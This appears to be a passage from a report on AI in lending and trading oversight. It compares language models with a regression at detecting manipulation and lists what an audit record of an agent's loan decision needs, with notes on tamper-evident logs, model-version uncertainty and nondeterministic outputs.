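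Language models might be more useful for tasks where nobody can write an exact rule, such as detecting manipulation. But in one test, a logistic regression using 17 simple features of the trading records had an F1 score of 89%, while four language models scored between 61% and 71%. The regression had learned from 900 labelled examples and the language models had none. The test also used the same kinds of manipulation as the training data, so the regression might do worse against a new kind. The language models had relied on account names that hinted at manipulation, and replacing these with neutral names had cut their scores by 8 to 18 points.

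### What an audit record must contain

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the assistant answered the customer, what instructions it had and who approved them. In many current systems, that information is scattered across software logs, settings files and emails.

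For a loan refused by an agent, a record that allowed someone to reconstruct the decision would include:

- the application, and every document or credit report the agent retrieved, as it stood that day
- the model's name, dated version and settings
- the exact prompts, lending rules and permissions in force
- what each agent passed to the next, and every action it tried, including any that other software blocked
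- who approved the system and any later change, when, and on what conditions

Han gives a mathematical minimum for such a record. Suppose an agent could have reached a refusal by eight materially different routes, all equally likely. The refusal alone doesn't show which route the agent took, so the record needs at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the route, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers. Even a record thousands of pages long is inadequate if nothing in it distinguishes the eight routes.

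A single missing record can also prevent the bank from reconstructing a decision. If an application passes through five handoffs and the bank has a 98% chance of recording each one properly, the bank will have a complete record only about 90% of the time.

Ojewale and colleagues want the record to be tamper-evident, so that any later edit would show. One way is to give each entry a short code computed from the entry before it, though this can't show that the original entries were accurate or complete.

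It may not even be certain which model made a decision. Luo and colleagues reached all four models through an outside service and recorded which one they had requested, but they caution that the service's labels don't prove which model answered. A bank that runs a model on its own computers avoids this problem and can keep the old version, but it still may not get identical results. When Han ran a larger local model as a chain of ten agents with the temperature at zero, two runs of the same case reached the same decision only about 91% of the time.

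A record of one decision also cannot show whether the agent judges risk well. The Claude Opus releases that Han tested came out about two months apart on average. A lender that adopted each new release would have changed models about six times before it could check its first one-year forecasts. It could avoid this by leaving the risk estimate to a separate credit model it controls, as CredWise does, and using agents only to gather and present the evidence.
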